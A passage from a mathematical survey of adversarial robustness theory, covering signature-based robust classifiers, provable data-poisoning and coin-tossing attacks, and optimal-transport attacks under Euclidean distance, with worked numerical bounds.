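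A polynomial-time attacker can make up to 5,000 changes and still succeeds hardly more often than the original 1%. Changing x requires forging a signature, and changing only σ leaves the prediction at h(x). Generating a new key pair and signing the altered x with it also fails, because 5,000 changes are too few to make the decoder return a different key.

The gap widens as the inputs grow. Signatures can be as short as a power of log n if there are exponentially hard one-way functions, which are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert. The code corrects a number of changes proportional to n.

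Garg and colleagues first considered using one pair of keys for all inputs, but this had two defects. The learner would have needed the verification key in addition to the examples, and if a learner may receive extra information, it could simply be given a robust classifier. Sampling the distribution would also have required the secret signing key. With fresh keys for every input, anyone can generate examples, and each example contains everything the classifier needs to check it.

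The result is consistent with the attacks on product distributions because it drops only the assumption of independence. The distance is still Hamming distance, the error can be 1%, and the attacker can query the classifier and sample the distribution. The security proof holds even if the attacker can also query the true labelling, as long as a polynomial-size circuit can compute it. The coordinates are not independent because the signature σ depends on both x and the key, so changing x makes the existing signature invalid. Under a product distribution, an attacker can change some coordinates without the others and still have a possible input.

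An attacker who adapted MUCIO to this distribution could still find errors. After choosing an altered x, the attacker could complete the input with a new pair of keys and a valid signature. But the encodings of two different keys differ in more than 10,000 places, so the completed input would be too far from the original.

The protection also fails if the attacker changes x before the signer signs it, because the signature then covers the altered version. A camera that signs its photographs would therefore give no protection against a sticker on a road sign.

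This classifier detects alterations but does not correct them, so one accidentally flipped bit in x makes it report tampering. For systems that must always output a label, such as a reader of traffic signs, Garg and colleagues give another construction, in which half of the inputs have label 1 and half label 0. Every input contains the same large number of copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The construction encodes both x and the verification key with an error-correcting code. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy of the signature is valid.

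To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy, which exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature. An unbounded attacker can find one by exhaustive search and so succeeds on half of all inputs, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot forge one and almost never succeeds. This classifier makes no errors before an attack, so the impossibility claim for error regions would not apply even if the coordinates were independent. The prediction-change version would apply in that case, because each label covers half of the inputs.

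Both constructions build the protection into the inputs, and ordinary photographs do not come with such signatures. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their problem might seem ad hoc, and they leave open whether hardness can protect classifiers for natural tasks such as image classification. They argue that the problem is relevant because nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robustness in any learning problem.

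Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If unbounded attackers succeed noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers against the classifiers from some efficient learning algorithm, on a distribution that is easy to sample, then some problems in NP are hard on average. In the proof, they train a classifier h, draw an input x with label y, and write the statement "some x′ within distance b of x has h(x′) ≠ y" as a Boolean formula. Any assignment that makes the formula true describes an adversarial example. Such assignments exist more often than a polynomial-time algorithm can find them. By combining many formulas into one, they widen this gap until almost every combined formula has a solution but efficient algorithms almost never find one. So if NP problems were easy on average, limiting attackers to polynomial time would not noticeably reduce their success against any classifier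 of this kind.

### Hard to attack or hard to learn

Computational limits can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed that even when a robust classifier exists and a polynomial number of examples is enough to identify one, finding it can be infeasible for learning algorithms that use the data only through statistical averages. Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan constructed further problems in which robust learning is hard. These results limit the learner's computing power but not the attacker's. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody limit the attacker's instead, and their attack works no matter how much computing power went into training the classifier.

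Signatures would be unnecessary if the new problem also had a classifier that resists even unbounded attackers, as human judgement does for small alterations to images. Garg and colleagues answer this objection by applying the signature construction to a problem that is already hard to learn robustly. Every polynomial-time learning algorithm for the resulting problem produces classifiers that an unbounded attacker can defeat on almost every input with a sublinear number of changes. But the classifier that checks signatures withstands polynomial-time attackers who can change a constant fraction of the input.

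## 2017 to 2021: efficient attacks on training data and coin-tossing protocols

The efficient attacks of 2018 and 2019 require independent coordinates. The examples in a training set are often drawn independently, even when the parts of each example, such as the pixels of a photograph, depend on each other. A training set of m independently drawn labelled examples follows a product distribution with m coordinates, each of which is a whole labelled example. The theorems therefore cover poisoning attacks on image and voice classifiers, but not evasion attacks.

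### A training set as a single point

The Hamming distance between two training sets is the number of positions where their examples differ. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody assume the learning algorithm is deterministic, so the training set alone determines the classifier h. The target set S contains every training set that leads to a classifier with some bad property. To check whether a training set is in S, the attacker runs the learning algorithm on it and tests the resulting classifier.

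The attacker may want the classifier to fail on one chosen test input x. S then contains the training sets whose classifiers mislabel x, and ε is the probability that a classifier trained on fresh data mislabels x. This probability can differ greatly from the classifier's overall error. For example, a learner whose classifiers err on 2% of inputs might mislabel a borderline x for 30% of training sets and an easy x for almost none.

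The attacker may instead want to lower the learner's confidence, which is the probability that the classifier's error stays below some limit, such as 5%. S then contains the training sets that lead to an error of 5% or more. The attacker can only estimate the error, by testing the classifier on random labelled examples, so the theorem guarantees an error of at least 4.95% rather than 5%.

A poisoning attacker who targets a single input x needs only the true label of x and a supply of labelled examples like those the learner collects, whereas an evasion attacker needs the true labels of a great many inputs. But the poisoning attacker must train a classifier for every membership query. If a partial expectation is near 50%, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 training runs.

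Every example the attacker inserts can have a correct label. The attack replaces a coordinate only with another value that the coordinate could have taken, so if the original data contain no labelling mistakes, every replacement is an input with its true label. A learner who checks each example separately will find nothing wrong, because only the selection of examples is unusual.

Because the efficient attacks are online, they also work while the learner is still collecting data. The attacker estimates the effect of later examples by drawing them at random.

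### Attackers who cannot choose the examples

In the first general poisoning attacks, the attacker had less freedom. In p-tampering, the attacker gains control of each example independently with probability p, and may replace the examples it controls with any correctly labelled ones. This is a restricted form of the malicious noise that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, which also allows wrong labels.

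Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's first attack of this kind, from 2017, uses a simple form of rejection. An attacker who controls the next example draws a random candidate for it, fills the remaining positions with random examples and trains a classifier. If the classifier has the bad property, the attacker uses the candidate. Otherwise, the attacker draws a new example and uses it without testing it.

The 2017 work also covered numerical losses, but its efficient attack had a weaker guarantee for them than for yes-or-no properties. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, gave an efficient attack with the stronger guarantee for both. For a bad property with initial probability ε, their polynomial-time attack raises the probability to at least

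ε/(1 − p(1 − ε)),

apart from a small estimation error. With ε = 10% and p = 10%, this is only 11%. Raising the probability from 10% to 50% takes p = 89%, so the attacker must control a fixed fraction of the data, however large the training set is.

For some learners, no p-tampering attacker could do much better. Suppose a spam filter recognises a new scam only if at least one of its 10,000 training emails is an instance of it. If each email is an instance with probability 0.00023, about 10% of training sets contain none, and the filter misses the scam. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the emails can remove only the instances among them, so the probability that none is left rises to just 0.1^0.9, or 12.6%. An attacker who can choose which emails to replace after seeing them can remove every instance with an average of 2.3 replacements.

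### From a fixed fraction to √m examples

Concentration of measure extends this advantage to every learner and every bad property. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that changing about √m examples can make a bad property almost certain if its initial probability is at least one over a polynomial in m. Their attacker needs unlimited computing power and must see the whole training set first. The additive attack of late 2018 removed both requirements, but it needs on the order of √m changes only if the bad property's initial probability is roughly constant. MUCIO extended the efficient attack to every non-negligible initial probability.

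The table compares how many examples an attacker needs under each result to raise the probability of a bad property from 10% to 99%. The p-tampering figures are the average numbers of examples the attacker controls, and the additive attack figures are the average numbers of replacements. The other two rows give budgets that suffice for 99% of training sets.

| Result | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
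|---|---|---|
| p-tampering guarantee | 9,989 | about 998,900 |
| Existence bound | 263 | 2,628 |
| Additive attack | about 4,600 | about 46,000 |
| MUCIO | 526 | 5,257 |

In the last three results, the fraction of examples the attacker must change falls as the training set grows. For MUCIO, it falls from 5.3% to 0.5%.

### Why robust learning is still possible

Etesami and colleagues argue that these theorems do not conflict with robust statistics, which studies how to learn from partly corrupted data. Robust methods bound the error of an estimate or a classifier, they note, whereas the attacks raise the probability of a yes-or-no property. For example, in 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues, and Lai and colleagues, showed how to estimate the parameters of some high-dimensional distributions in polynomial time, even if an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the data. The error of their estimates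 depends on that fraction but not on the dimension.

The 10,000 fair bits illustrate the difference. Suppose that each bit is a training example and a learner estimates the proportion of ones. The estimate is 50.83% or more for about 5% of training sets. By changing 183 bits, an attacker can raise the probability of such an estimate to about 98%. But those changes move the estimate by at most 1.83 percentage points, the fraction of the data altered, so the error typically remains small.

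The same reasoning applies to a classifier's error. Suppose that for more than half of all training sets, a learner keeps its error below 5% even after an attacker has changed 1,000 of the 10,000 examples. The existence bound then implies that without an attack, the error reaches 5% for fewer than one training set in 10⁴³. Simple learners can be this reliable. Suppose a learner has a list of a million rules, including the true one, and picks a rule that agrees with all 10,000 examples. The probability that its error is 5% or more is at most a million times 0.95^10,000, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The attack on confidence doesn't apply to such a learner, because it requires a non-negligible probability of high error before the attack.

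An attacker can make a learner fail on a particular input almost every time, even when the learner's overall error is bounded. If the learner's classifiers err on 2% of inputs, the learner must get some inputs wrong with probability at least 2%, and the attacker can target one of these. The classifier's error on all other inputs may hardly change.

How much an attacker can raise the overall error depends on whether the attacker chooses which examples to replace. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved in their paper on p-tampering that learning remains possible for every constant p below 1, provided that some available classifier fits the true labels perfectly. Because the inserted examples have correct labels, a classifier that agrees with all the data also agrees with the untouched examples, which are still a random sample. But if the attacker can choose which examples to replace after seeing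 them, learning can fail. For example, two candidate rules might differ only on a region that contains 1% of inputs. An attacker who can replace slightly more than 1% of the examples can remove every example from that region, so the learner cannot tell which rule is true.

Partition-and-vote defences protect individual predictions, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The learner divides the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and outputs the label with the most votes. Changing one example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose there are 200 parts of 50 examples each, and 130 classifiers label an email "spam" while 70 label it "not spam". An attacker has to change at least 30 votes to produce a tie, so the learner can certify that changing 29 or fewer examples would not alter the prediction.

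Such a certificate applies to one training set and one input, and concentration limits how often large certificates can occur. If each of the 200 parts counts as one coordinate and the vote is wrong on x for 5% of training sets, then by the existence bound, 99% of training sets can be turned into one that gives the wrong answer by changing at most √(200·ln 2,000), or about 39, parts. So at most 1% of training sets can give a correct prediction with a larger certificate.

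Larger certificates are common only when the vote is almost never wrong without an attack. If each of the 200 classifiers errs on x with probability 30%, a typical vote has 60 errors, and the learner can certify it against 39 changes. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of 100 or more errors by e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million. A voting defence can thus withstand dozens of changes on inputs where its initial failure probability ε is tiny, but inputs with a larger ε remain open to attack.

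### Data from several providers

Training data may also come from several organisations, some of which an attacker controls. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, model an attacker who controls k of N data providers. Whenever one of these k providers sends data, the attacker can shift the data's distribution from the honest one by a statistical distance of at most p, so no event's probability changes by more than p. The model includes both complete control of the k providers' data (p = 1) and ordinary p-tampering (k = N).

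If the bad property has constant probability, a polynomial-time attacker can raise it by an amount of order p·k/N. For example, if the initial probability is 50% and the attacker fully controls two of ten providers, the guaranteed gain is about 2.5 percentage points.

The proof could not simply reuse the earlier analysis of p-tampering, which required the attacker to gain control of each example independently. An attacker who picks k of the N providers at random controls each example with probability k/N, but gains control of all the examples from one provider together. In the new attack, the attacker repeats the rejection step, drawing a candidate and random later data each time, until the completed training set leads to a bad classifier, and then submits that candidate.

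The gain is small because the attacker has to choose the providers in advance. In the spam example, suppose ten providers each supply a tenth of the emails. An attacker who controls two of them can remove the scam only from their data, so the probability that no instance remains rises from 10% to 0.1^0.8, or about 16%. No case is worse for an attacker with unlimited computing power, because Ben-Or and Linial proved that some choice of k of the N parties always lets such an attacker raise a probability of ε to at least ε^(1 − k/N).

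### Corrupting parties during a protocol

In collective coin flipping, an attacker is also much weaker if it must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol begins. Haitner and Karidi-Heller recount that Boppana and Narayanan designed a protocol that withstands such an attacker even if it corrupts any constant fraction of the parties below one half. Many such protocols elect a leader, who then tosses the coin. An adaptive attacker, who chooses parties as the protocol runs, can defeat these protocols by corrupting the leader after the election.

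A strong adaptive attacker, who reads each message before deciding whether to corrupt its sender, is more powerful still. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no one-round protocol with n parties can withstand more than √n corruptions by such an attacker, however long the messages are. Their proof shortens the messages to one bit each, in two steps, while keeping most of the protocol's resistance. It then applies the limit that Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved for one-bit messages in 1989.

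With the additive attack or MUCIO, this attacker can efficiently force a chosen outcome, even if parties respond to earlier messages. If a protocol outputs 1 with probability 1/n³, MUCIO can make the output almost certainly 1 by replacing √n messages, up to a logarithmic factor. The attack has to sample random continuations of the protocol, which is easy if the parties' messages reveal all their random choices.

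These attacks assume that each party sends only one message. In 2020, Haitner and Karidi-Heller removed this restriction for attackers who must decide whether to corrupt a party before seeing its next message. They proved that corrupting about √n of the n parties is enough to control the outcome of any protocol, however many messages each party sends. This settled Ben-Or and Linial's 1985 conjecture, up to logarithmic factors.

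A party that speaks many times may influence the outcome only slightly with each message, so an attack that waits for one influential message can miss that party. Haitner and Karidi-Heller's attacker corrupts the next speaker with a probability proportional to the larger of 1/√n and the standard deviation that the speaker's message would cause in the expected outcome. The attacker then makes favourable messages somewhat more likely instead of always sending the best one. This keeps the attacked protocol similar to an honest run and so easier to analyze.

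The theorem guarantees control in only one direction, which the attacker cannot choose. The probability of failure also falls slowly, like 1/log log n. With natural logarithms, 1/log log n is still 0.33 for a billion parties.

A result about parties that speak repeatedly would let a poisoning attacker corrupt data sources instead of individual examples, so a source that supplies a thousand examples would count as one corruption. But poisoning, like evasion, requires an attack whose direction the attacker can choose. Haitner and Karidi-Heller announced, as work in progress, an attack that works in both directions with about √n corruptions, for attackers who see each message before deciding whether to corrupt its sender.

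### Fewer than √n corruptions

The earlier efficient attacks give no useful guarantee to someone who can replace only one message, or ten. Etesami and colleagues filled this gap in 2021. If a protocol outputs 1 with probability ε and each party sends one message, a polynomial-time attacker who replaces at most k messages can raise this probability by an amount arbitrarily close to

(1 − (1 − ε/√n)^k) · (1 − e⁻² − ε).

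For small k and constant ε, the gain is of order k/√n.

The proof uses the additive attack again because each of that attack's replacements raises the expected outcome by at least λ. MUCIO's replacements guarantee only a relative gain, which may be tiny in absolute terms. With λ = ε/√n, an additive attacker with no limit on replacements obtains a 1 with probability at least 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. If this attacker makes no replacements, the protocol runs as it would without an attack, so the probability of obtaining a 1 with no replacements is at most ε. The attacker therefore makes at least one replacement with probability at least 1 − e⁻² − ε.

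An attacker limited to one replacement behaves identically until that replacement and then stops. The gain is therefore at least λ·(1 − e⁻² − ε). Applying the same argument to each later replacement gives the formula for k.

A majority vote limits how much the theorem could be improved. When 10,001 voters each send a fair random bit, an attacker's best strategy is to turn k zeros into ones. The table compares the resulting gain, in percentage points, with the general guarantee for ε = 50%.

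| Messages replaced | Guaranteed gain, any protocol | Largest possible gain, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 14 | 48 |

The same guarantee applies to training data, with m examples in place of n messages. If a bad property has a probability of 50%, changing one example out of 10,000 can raise that probability by 0.18 percentage points. A p-tampering attacker who controls one example on average has a guaranteed gain of only 0.0025 points, about 70 times less. An attacker cannot practically try every possible single change, because an example such as an email has too many possible values, and an attacker who works during data collection does not yet know the later examples.

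For protocols in which every message is a fair bit, Etesami and colleagues found exactly how much bias an attacker can guarantee. If the protocol outputs 1 with at least the probability that n fair bits contain t or more ones, an attacker who can replace k messages can raise the probability of that output to the probability that n fair bits contain t − k or more ones. When the initial probability is non-negligible, a polynomial-time attacker can come arbitrarily close to this value. This gives an efficient version of Harper's theorem on the expansion of sets of bit strings, for sets whose probability equals that of a Hamming ball.

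For evasion attacks on 10,000 fair bits, this removes MUCIO's extra constant factor. If a classifier errs on at least about 5% of strings, the share with 5,083 or more ones, an efficient attacker can reach an error from nearly 98% of strings with at most 183 flips, whatever the shape of the error region. MUCIO's general guarantee required 551 changes for 99%. The 183-flip guarantee depends on the attacker seeing each bit before deciding whether to flip it. If the error region is the set of strings with at least 5,083 ones, an attacker who chose 183 positions without seeing their bits would succeed only about 57% of the time, because about half of the chosen bits would already be ones.

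## 2019 to 2025: efficient attacks under Euclidean distance

MUCIO limits how many coordinates an attacker changes, but Euclidean distance depends on how far each coordinate moves. An attack can be small in one distance and large in the other. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers and a classifier errs when they add up to 164.5 or more, which happens for 5% of inputs. An input whose coordinates add up to 0 becomes an error if every coordinate rises by 0.01645. This changes all 10,000 coordinates, the largest possible Hamming distance, but the Euclidean distance is only 1.645. Raising just 55 coordinates by 3 each also causes an error, but the Euclidean distance is then about 22.

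A typical input from a standard Gaussian in n = 10,000 dimensions has a norm of about 100. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if an error region has probability 5%, at least 99% of inputs lie within 3.97 of it, and this distance does not depend on n. In 2019, Etesami and colleagues gave an efficient attack on Gaussian data under Euclidean distance, but its guaranteed distance grew with n. They left open whether a polynomial-time attack could avoid that growth, and Beigi and colleagues showed in 2025 that it could.

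### Reductions between spaces

The 2019 paper's general method for leaving Hamming distance behind is a reduction, which turns an attack on one space into an attack on another. The attacker wants to reach S from a point x in the first space and already has an efficient attack for the second. A reduction supplies two polynomial-time maps, a forward map F from the first space to the second and a return map G, both of which may use randomness. They must meet three conditions:

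1. **Matching distributions.** F turns a random point of the first space into an almost exactly random point of the second, and G does the same in the opposite direction.
2. **Lipschitz return map.** If two points of the second space are a distance d apart, G sends them to points at most w·d + r apart, for a stretch factor w and a small slack r.
3. **Near-inverse maps.** Applying F to x and then G to the result gives a point within r of x.

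The attacker computes F(x), runs the known attack on it and applies G to the result. If the known attack moves F(x) by at most b, the final point is at most wb + 2r from x. The near-inverse condition contributes r to this bound, and the Lipschitz condition contributes wb + r. The known attack succeeds on most points but not all, so F(x) must look like a random point of the second space, which the first condition ensures.

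The attack in the second space also needs a target set. Because G may be random, the attacker aims for the points that G sends into S with probability at least ε/2. These points have a total probability of at least about ε/2, since otherwise G would land in S less often than S's own probability allows. The attacker can test whether a point qualifies by applying G to it many times, and at the end applies G repeatedly until the result is in S. (The 2019 paper prints 1/2 as the threshold in place of ε/2, but the target set could then be empty.)

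Existence proofs such as the one by Shafahi and colleagues for the unit cube need only a return map that shrinks distances. An attacker who starts from a particular x must also compute a matching point in the other space.

### Gaussian data under ℓ1

Etesami and colleagues applied their reduction to Gaussian data under ℓ1 distance, following a construction that Sergey Bobkov had used for an existence proof in 1997. The number of ones among n fair bits is approximately Gaussian, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The forward map therefore replaces each coordinate xᵢ by a random string of n bits in which the number of ones is

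n/2 + xᵢ·√n/2,

rounded to a whole number. With n = 10,000, a coordinate of 0.3 becomes a string with 5,015 ones. The return map counts the ones and draws a Gaussian number from the interval of values that round to that count. An input with n coordinates becomes a string of n² bits.

Flipping one bit moves one coordinate by about 2/√n, so this is the stretch factor w. MUCIO needs at most 2n·√(ln(1/(εδ))) flips among n² bits, and multiplying by w gives an ℓ1 distance of

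4·√(n · ln(1/(εδ))).

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,150 after halving ε for the target set, compared with a typical ℓ1 norm of about 8,000. Rounding can add as much as 400. No attack could achieve a distance of lower order than √n for every error region. In the example at the start of this section, raising the sum by 164.5 requires an ℓ1 distance of at least 164.5, or 1.645·√n.

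The 2019 paper's formula for the forward map mistakenly divides xᵢ by √n instead of multiplying. The paper's Gaussian has standard deviation 1/2, so the count should be n/2 + xᵢ·√n. For n = 10,000, the printed formula would give a count of 5,000 for practically every input, and the bit strings would look nothing like random ones. The printed return map has the correct scale, but its intervals are half as wide as they should be. The paper's allowance for rounding, 1/√n, covers only one of the n coordinates.

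The distributions also match less exactly than the paper states. Counts of ones differ slightly from rounded Gaussian numbers, and over all n coordinates the difference adds up to a statistical distance of order 1/√n, or roughly 0.2% for n = 10,000. This matters only for very small error regions. Using more bits per coordinate, such as n² or n³, reduces both this difference and the rounding error. The main term stays the same because each flip moves a coordinate less, while MUCIO's budget grows in proportion.

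### The Euclidean bounds of 2019

For Euclidean distance, Etesami and colleagues used a shorter argument. Very large coordinates are so rare in Gaussian data that the attacker can ignore every input that has one. In the remaining inputs, each coordinate is at most of order √(log n), so changing a coordinate moves it by at most that much. MUCIO changes about √n coordinates, up to logarithmic factors, so the Euclidean distance is of order

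n^(1/4),

times a power of log n, provided that ε and δ are at least one over a polynomial in n.

This is a vanishing fraction of the typical norm √n, but it shrinks slowly. For n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the argument allows about 600 changes of up to 10 each, for a distance of 246. Two random inputs are about 141 apart, so the attacker could do better by submitting a random misclassified input. By the same calculation, the guarantee becomes useful only when n is above about 130,000.

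The bit-string reduction can produce a large Euclidean distance because MUCIO's guarantee limits the number of flipped bits but not how they are spread over the coordinates. With n = 10,000, MUCIO flips up to about 58,000 of the 100 million bits. If the flips were spread evenly over the 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate would move by about 0.12, and the Euclidean distance would be about 12. If they instead moved 230 coordinates by 5 each, the distance would be about 76.

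Etesami and colleagues extended the Euclidean result to the unit sphere, whose coordinates are not independent. The attacker multiplies x by a random length, chosen so that the resulting vector is Gaussian, and then alters that vector to reach the set of vectors that point in the direction of an error. Scaling the altered vector back to length 1 divides the distance by about √n, so the bound is of order n^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors. The existence bounds are of order √(ln(1/(εδ))) for the Gaussian and 1/√n times that for the unit sphere, so each efficient bound is larger by a factor of about n^(1/4).

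### Moving a whole distribution

Beigi and colleagues used optimal transport, which looks for a way to turn random points from one distribution into random points from another while moving them as little as possible on average. They measured movement by squared Euclidean distance. The starting distribution is the standard Gaussian in n dimensions, and the target ν is the same Gaussian restricted to S. A random point from ν is a naturally occurring error, so a transport to ν turns every input into an error.

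Talagrand proved in 1996 that a cheap transport always exists. His transport inequality states that the Gaussian can be turned into any distribution ν at an average squared distance of at most

2·KL(ν, Gaussian).

The KL divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how much ν differs from the Gaussian. It is the average, over random points from ν, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. When ν is the Gaussian restricted to a set S of probability ε, its density is 1/ε times the Gaussian's everywhere in S. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore always ln(1/ε), and the bound is

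2·ln(1/ε).

For ε = 0.05 this is 5.99, whatever the dimension. The square root, 2.45, also bounds the average distance.

Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, reproduce Talagrand's short proof for one dimension. Let T be the increasing function that turns a Gaussian number x into a number T(x) with distribution ν. Writing the density of ν in terms of T and integrating by parts shows that the KL divergence equals

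½ · average of (T(x) − x)² + average of (T′(x) − 1 − ln T′(x)),

where T′ is the slope of T. The second average is never negative, because t − 1 is at least ln t for every positive t. The average squared distance is therefore at most twice the KL divergence. If ν is a shifted copy of the Gaussian, the slope is 1 everywhere, the second average is zero and the bound is exact.

The proof extends to n dimensions by treating the coordinates in order. The KL divergence of an n-dimensional distribution from a product distribution is the sum of n terms, one for each coordinate given those before it, and the one-dimensional inequality applies to each term. The resulting transport, called the Knothe–Rosenblatt transport, is online, meaning that the choice of yᵢ depends only on the first i coordinates of x. Beigi and colleagues prove that no online transport from a product distribution to the same target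 has a smaller expected sum of squared differences.

An online transport may have to change its input much more than an unrestricted one does. Beigi and colleagues give an example with n fair bits, in which the target distribution is uniform except that a tiny probability has moved from one string to another that differs only in the first bit. An unrestricted transport flips that bit with the same tiny probability, but an online transport must also correct the distribution at every later bit, so it makes n times as many changes on average. For Gaussian data, Talagrand's bound still holds for the online transport, so an attacker can work through the coordinates in order and stay within the bound of 2·ln(1/ε).

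How close the transport's average squared distance comes to that bound depends on the error region. If the classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1.645, the average is about 4.7. If it errs whenever the sum of 10,000 coordinates exceeds 164.5, the online transport's average is close to 5.99. Each coordinate then affects the sum only slightly, so its distribution given the earlier coordinates is nearly a shifted Gaussian, for which Talagrand's inequality is an equality.

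### Matching samples one coordinate at a time

Talagrand's proof uses the exact distribution of each coordinate, which an attacker with only a membership oracle does not know. The algorithm of Beigi and colleagues replaces it with random samples. Suppose that the attacker has already chosen y₁ to yᵢ₋₁. For coordinate i, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw k − 1 fresh Gaussian numbers and add xᵢ to them, which makes k source values.
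2. Draw k values of coordinate i from the target distribution, given the coordinates y₁ to yᵢ₋₁.
3. Sort both lists and match the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.
4. Use the partner of xᵢ as yᵢ.

For example, suppose that k = 5, xᵢ = 0.4, and the four fresh numbers are −1.1, −0.3, 0.9 and 1.6. Then xᵢ is the third smallest of the five. If the target values are −1.0, −0.2, 0.45, 0.95 and 1.7, the attacker sets yᵢ to the third of these, 0.45. A real attack would use far more samples, because with only five the two lists often differ by much more than this.

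The attack always ends in S, even when k is small. Since xᵢ is a random Gaussian number, it is equally likely to have any position among the k source values. Its partner is therefore equally likely to be any of the k target values, which makes it a fair draw from the target distribution. After n coordinates, y is exactly a random point of S. The altered inputs follow the same distribution as the classifier's natural errors, so a defender who sees only those inputs cannot tell statistically that an attacker produced them.

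A larger k brings the matched values closer together, since a million random numbers densely fill the typical range of a single coordinate. The algorithm matches coordinates separately because increasing k would help much less if it sampled and matched whole inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, two independent Gaussian points are about 141 apart, so even the best matching between two lists of a million points would move almost every point by nearly that distance.

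Beigi and colleagues bound the cost of using samples. The square root of the average squared distance is at most

√(2·ln(1/ε)) + O(√(n/√k)).

The second term becomes small when k is well above n². For ε = 0.05, the upper bound on the average squared distance then approaches 5.99, and the typical move is about 2.4% of the norm when n = 10,000. The transport usually changes every coordinate slightly, whereas MUCIO completely replaced a few and left the rest unchanged.

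The algorithm also works when the source is another product distribution and when the target is not a restricted version of the source, as long as the attacker can sample each coordinate of the target given the earlier ones. Beigi and colleagues mention language models that generate one token at a time as an example. They also show that the transport can run in reverse, turning random points of S into Gaussian points at the same transport cost.

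### What the conditional samples cost

In step 2, the attacker needs samples of coordinate i from random errors that begin with y₁ to yᵢ₋₁, and gets them by rejection sampling. The attacker fills in coordinates i to n with random Gaussian numbers and uses the membership oracle to check whether the completed point is in S. The attacker repeats this with new numbers until the point is in S, then keeps its i-th coordinate as a sample.

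One sample takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the partial expectation. MUCIO needed an abort rule because p could become extremely small. The transport doesn't need one because it rarely reaches a beginning with a small p. Since y is a random point of S, each beginning occurs p/ε times as often as it would in ordinary data. Multiplying this by the 1/p attempts cancels p, so the average number of attempts is at most 1/ε at every coordinate.

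With k samples for each of n coordinates, the attack makes at most kn/ε queries on average, which is 200,000k for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05. Because k has to be well above n², the guaranteed attack is again polynomial but impractical. With the constants in the proof, keeping the second term of the bound within 10% of the first takes more than 10¹⁵ samples per coordinate and more than 10²⁰ queries. The bound on the sampling error comes from a general result about random samples, so a smaller k may be enough in practice.

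### How often the attack moves an input far

An average distance of 2.45 allows a few inputs to move much farther. Beigi and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to the distance and conclude that, for all but a fraction δ of inputs, the attack moves x by at most slightly more than

√(2·ln(1/ε))/δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this is 245, which is more than the distance between two random inputs when n = 10,000. Their theorem supports a better bound, because it limits the average squared distance. Applying Markov's inequality to the square gives

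√(2·ln(1/ε)/δ),

which is 24.5 in the same example. The table compares the guarantees for 99% of inputs with ε = 0.05.

| Distance for 99% of inputs | n = 10,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through Hamming distance, 2019 | 246 | about 3,200 |
| Transport, Markov on the distance | 245 | 245 |
| Transport, Markov on the squared distance | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Existence bound | 3.97 | 3.97 |
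| Typical norm of an input, for comparison | 100 | 10,000 |

The transport therefore settles how the distance depends on n, and the average distance has the right dependence on ε. The distance's dependence on δ is still much worse than in the existence bound or in MUCIO's bound for Hamming distance, where δ appears only inside a logarithm.

Transport inequalities can also prove an existence bound that is logarithmic in δ. Gozlan and Léonard describe the argument, which goes back to work by Katalin Marton in 1986. Let B be the set of all inputs farther than r from S, and let δ be its probability. Every transport from S to B moves each point more than r. One way to get from S to B is to transport random points of S to the whole Gaussian, at an average distance of at most √(2·ln(1/ε)), and then to B, at an average distance of at most √(2·ln(1/δ)). So r is at most the sum of these two square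 roots, which is 5.48 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) gives a version of this bound for any space with a suitable transport inequality.

Marton's argument shows that few inputs are far from S, but this does not improve the guarantee for the algorithm, which may move an input a long way even when S is close. The algorithm has to reproduce the whole distribution of errors, so it does not look for the error nearest to a given input.

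### The cube and the sphere

Beigi and colleagues extend the result to other spaces with their own reductions. For uniform random points in the unit cube, the return map applies the Gaussian distribution function Φ to each coordinate, as in the existence proof by Shafahi and colleagues, and the forward map applies its inverse. The two maps are exact inverses and match the distributions exactly, so the reduction adds no approximation error. Φ shortens every distance by a factor of at least 2.5, so the bound √(2·ln(1/ε)) also holds in the cube and can be lowered by that factor. For ε = 0.05, it falls from 2.45 to 0.98.

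For ℓ1 distance, the bound for both the Gaussian and the cube is √n times the Euclidean bound, because the ℓ1 length of a vector is at most √n times its Euclidean length. The printed result for the cube has the wrong sign on the exponent of n, which would make the ℓ1 bound shrink as n grows. For Gaussian data with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the average ℓ1 distance is at most about 245.

The cube result is a much weaker but efficient counterpart to Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about image classes. Suppose a classifier assigns a class's label to at most half of the cube. The average squared distance to a point with another label is then at most 2·ln 2/(2π), or 0.22, so by Markov's inequality the attack moves at most 5.5% of uniformly random points farther than 2. For a class whose density is at most U, this fraction can be U times as large, so the bound is vacuous once U exceeds 18. At the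 same distance, Shafahi and colleagues' existence theorem remains informative until U reaches about 3.6 million.

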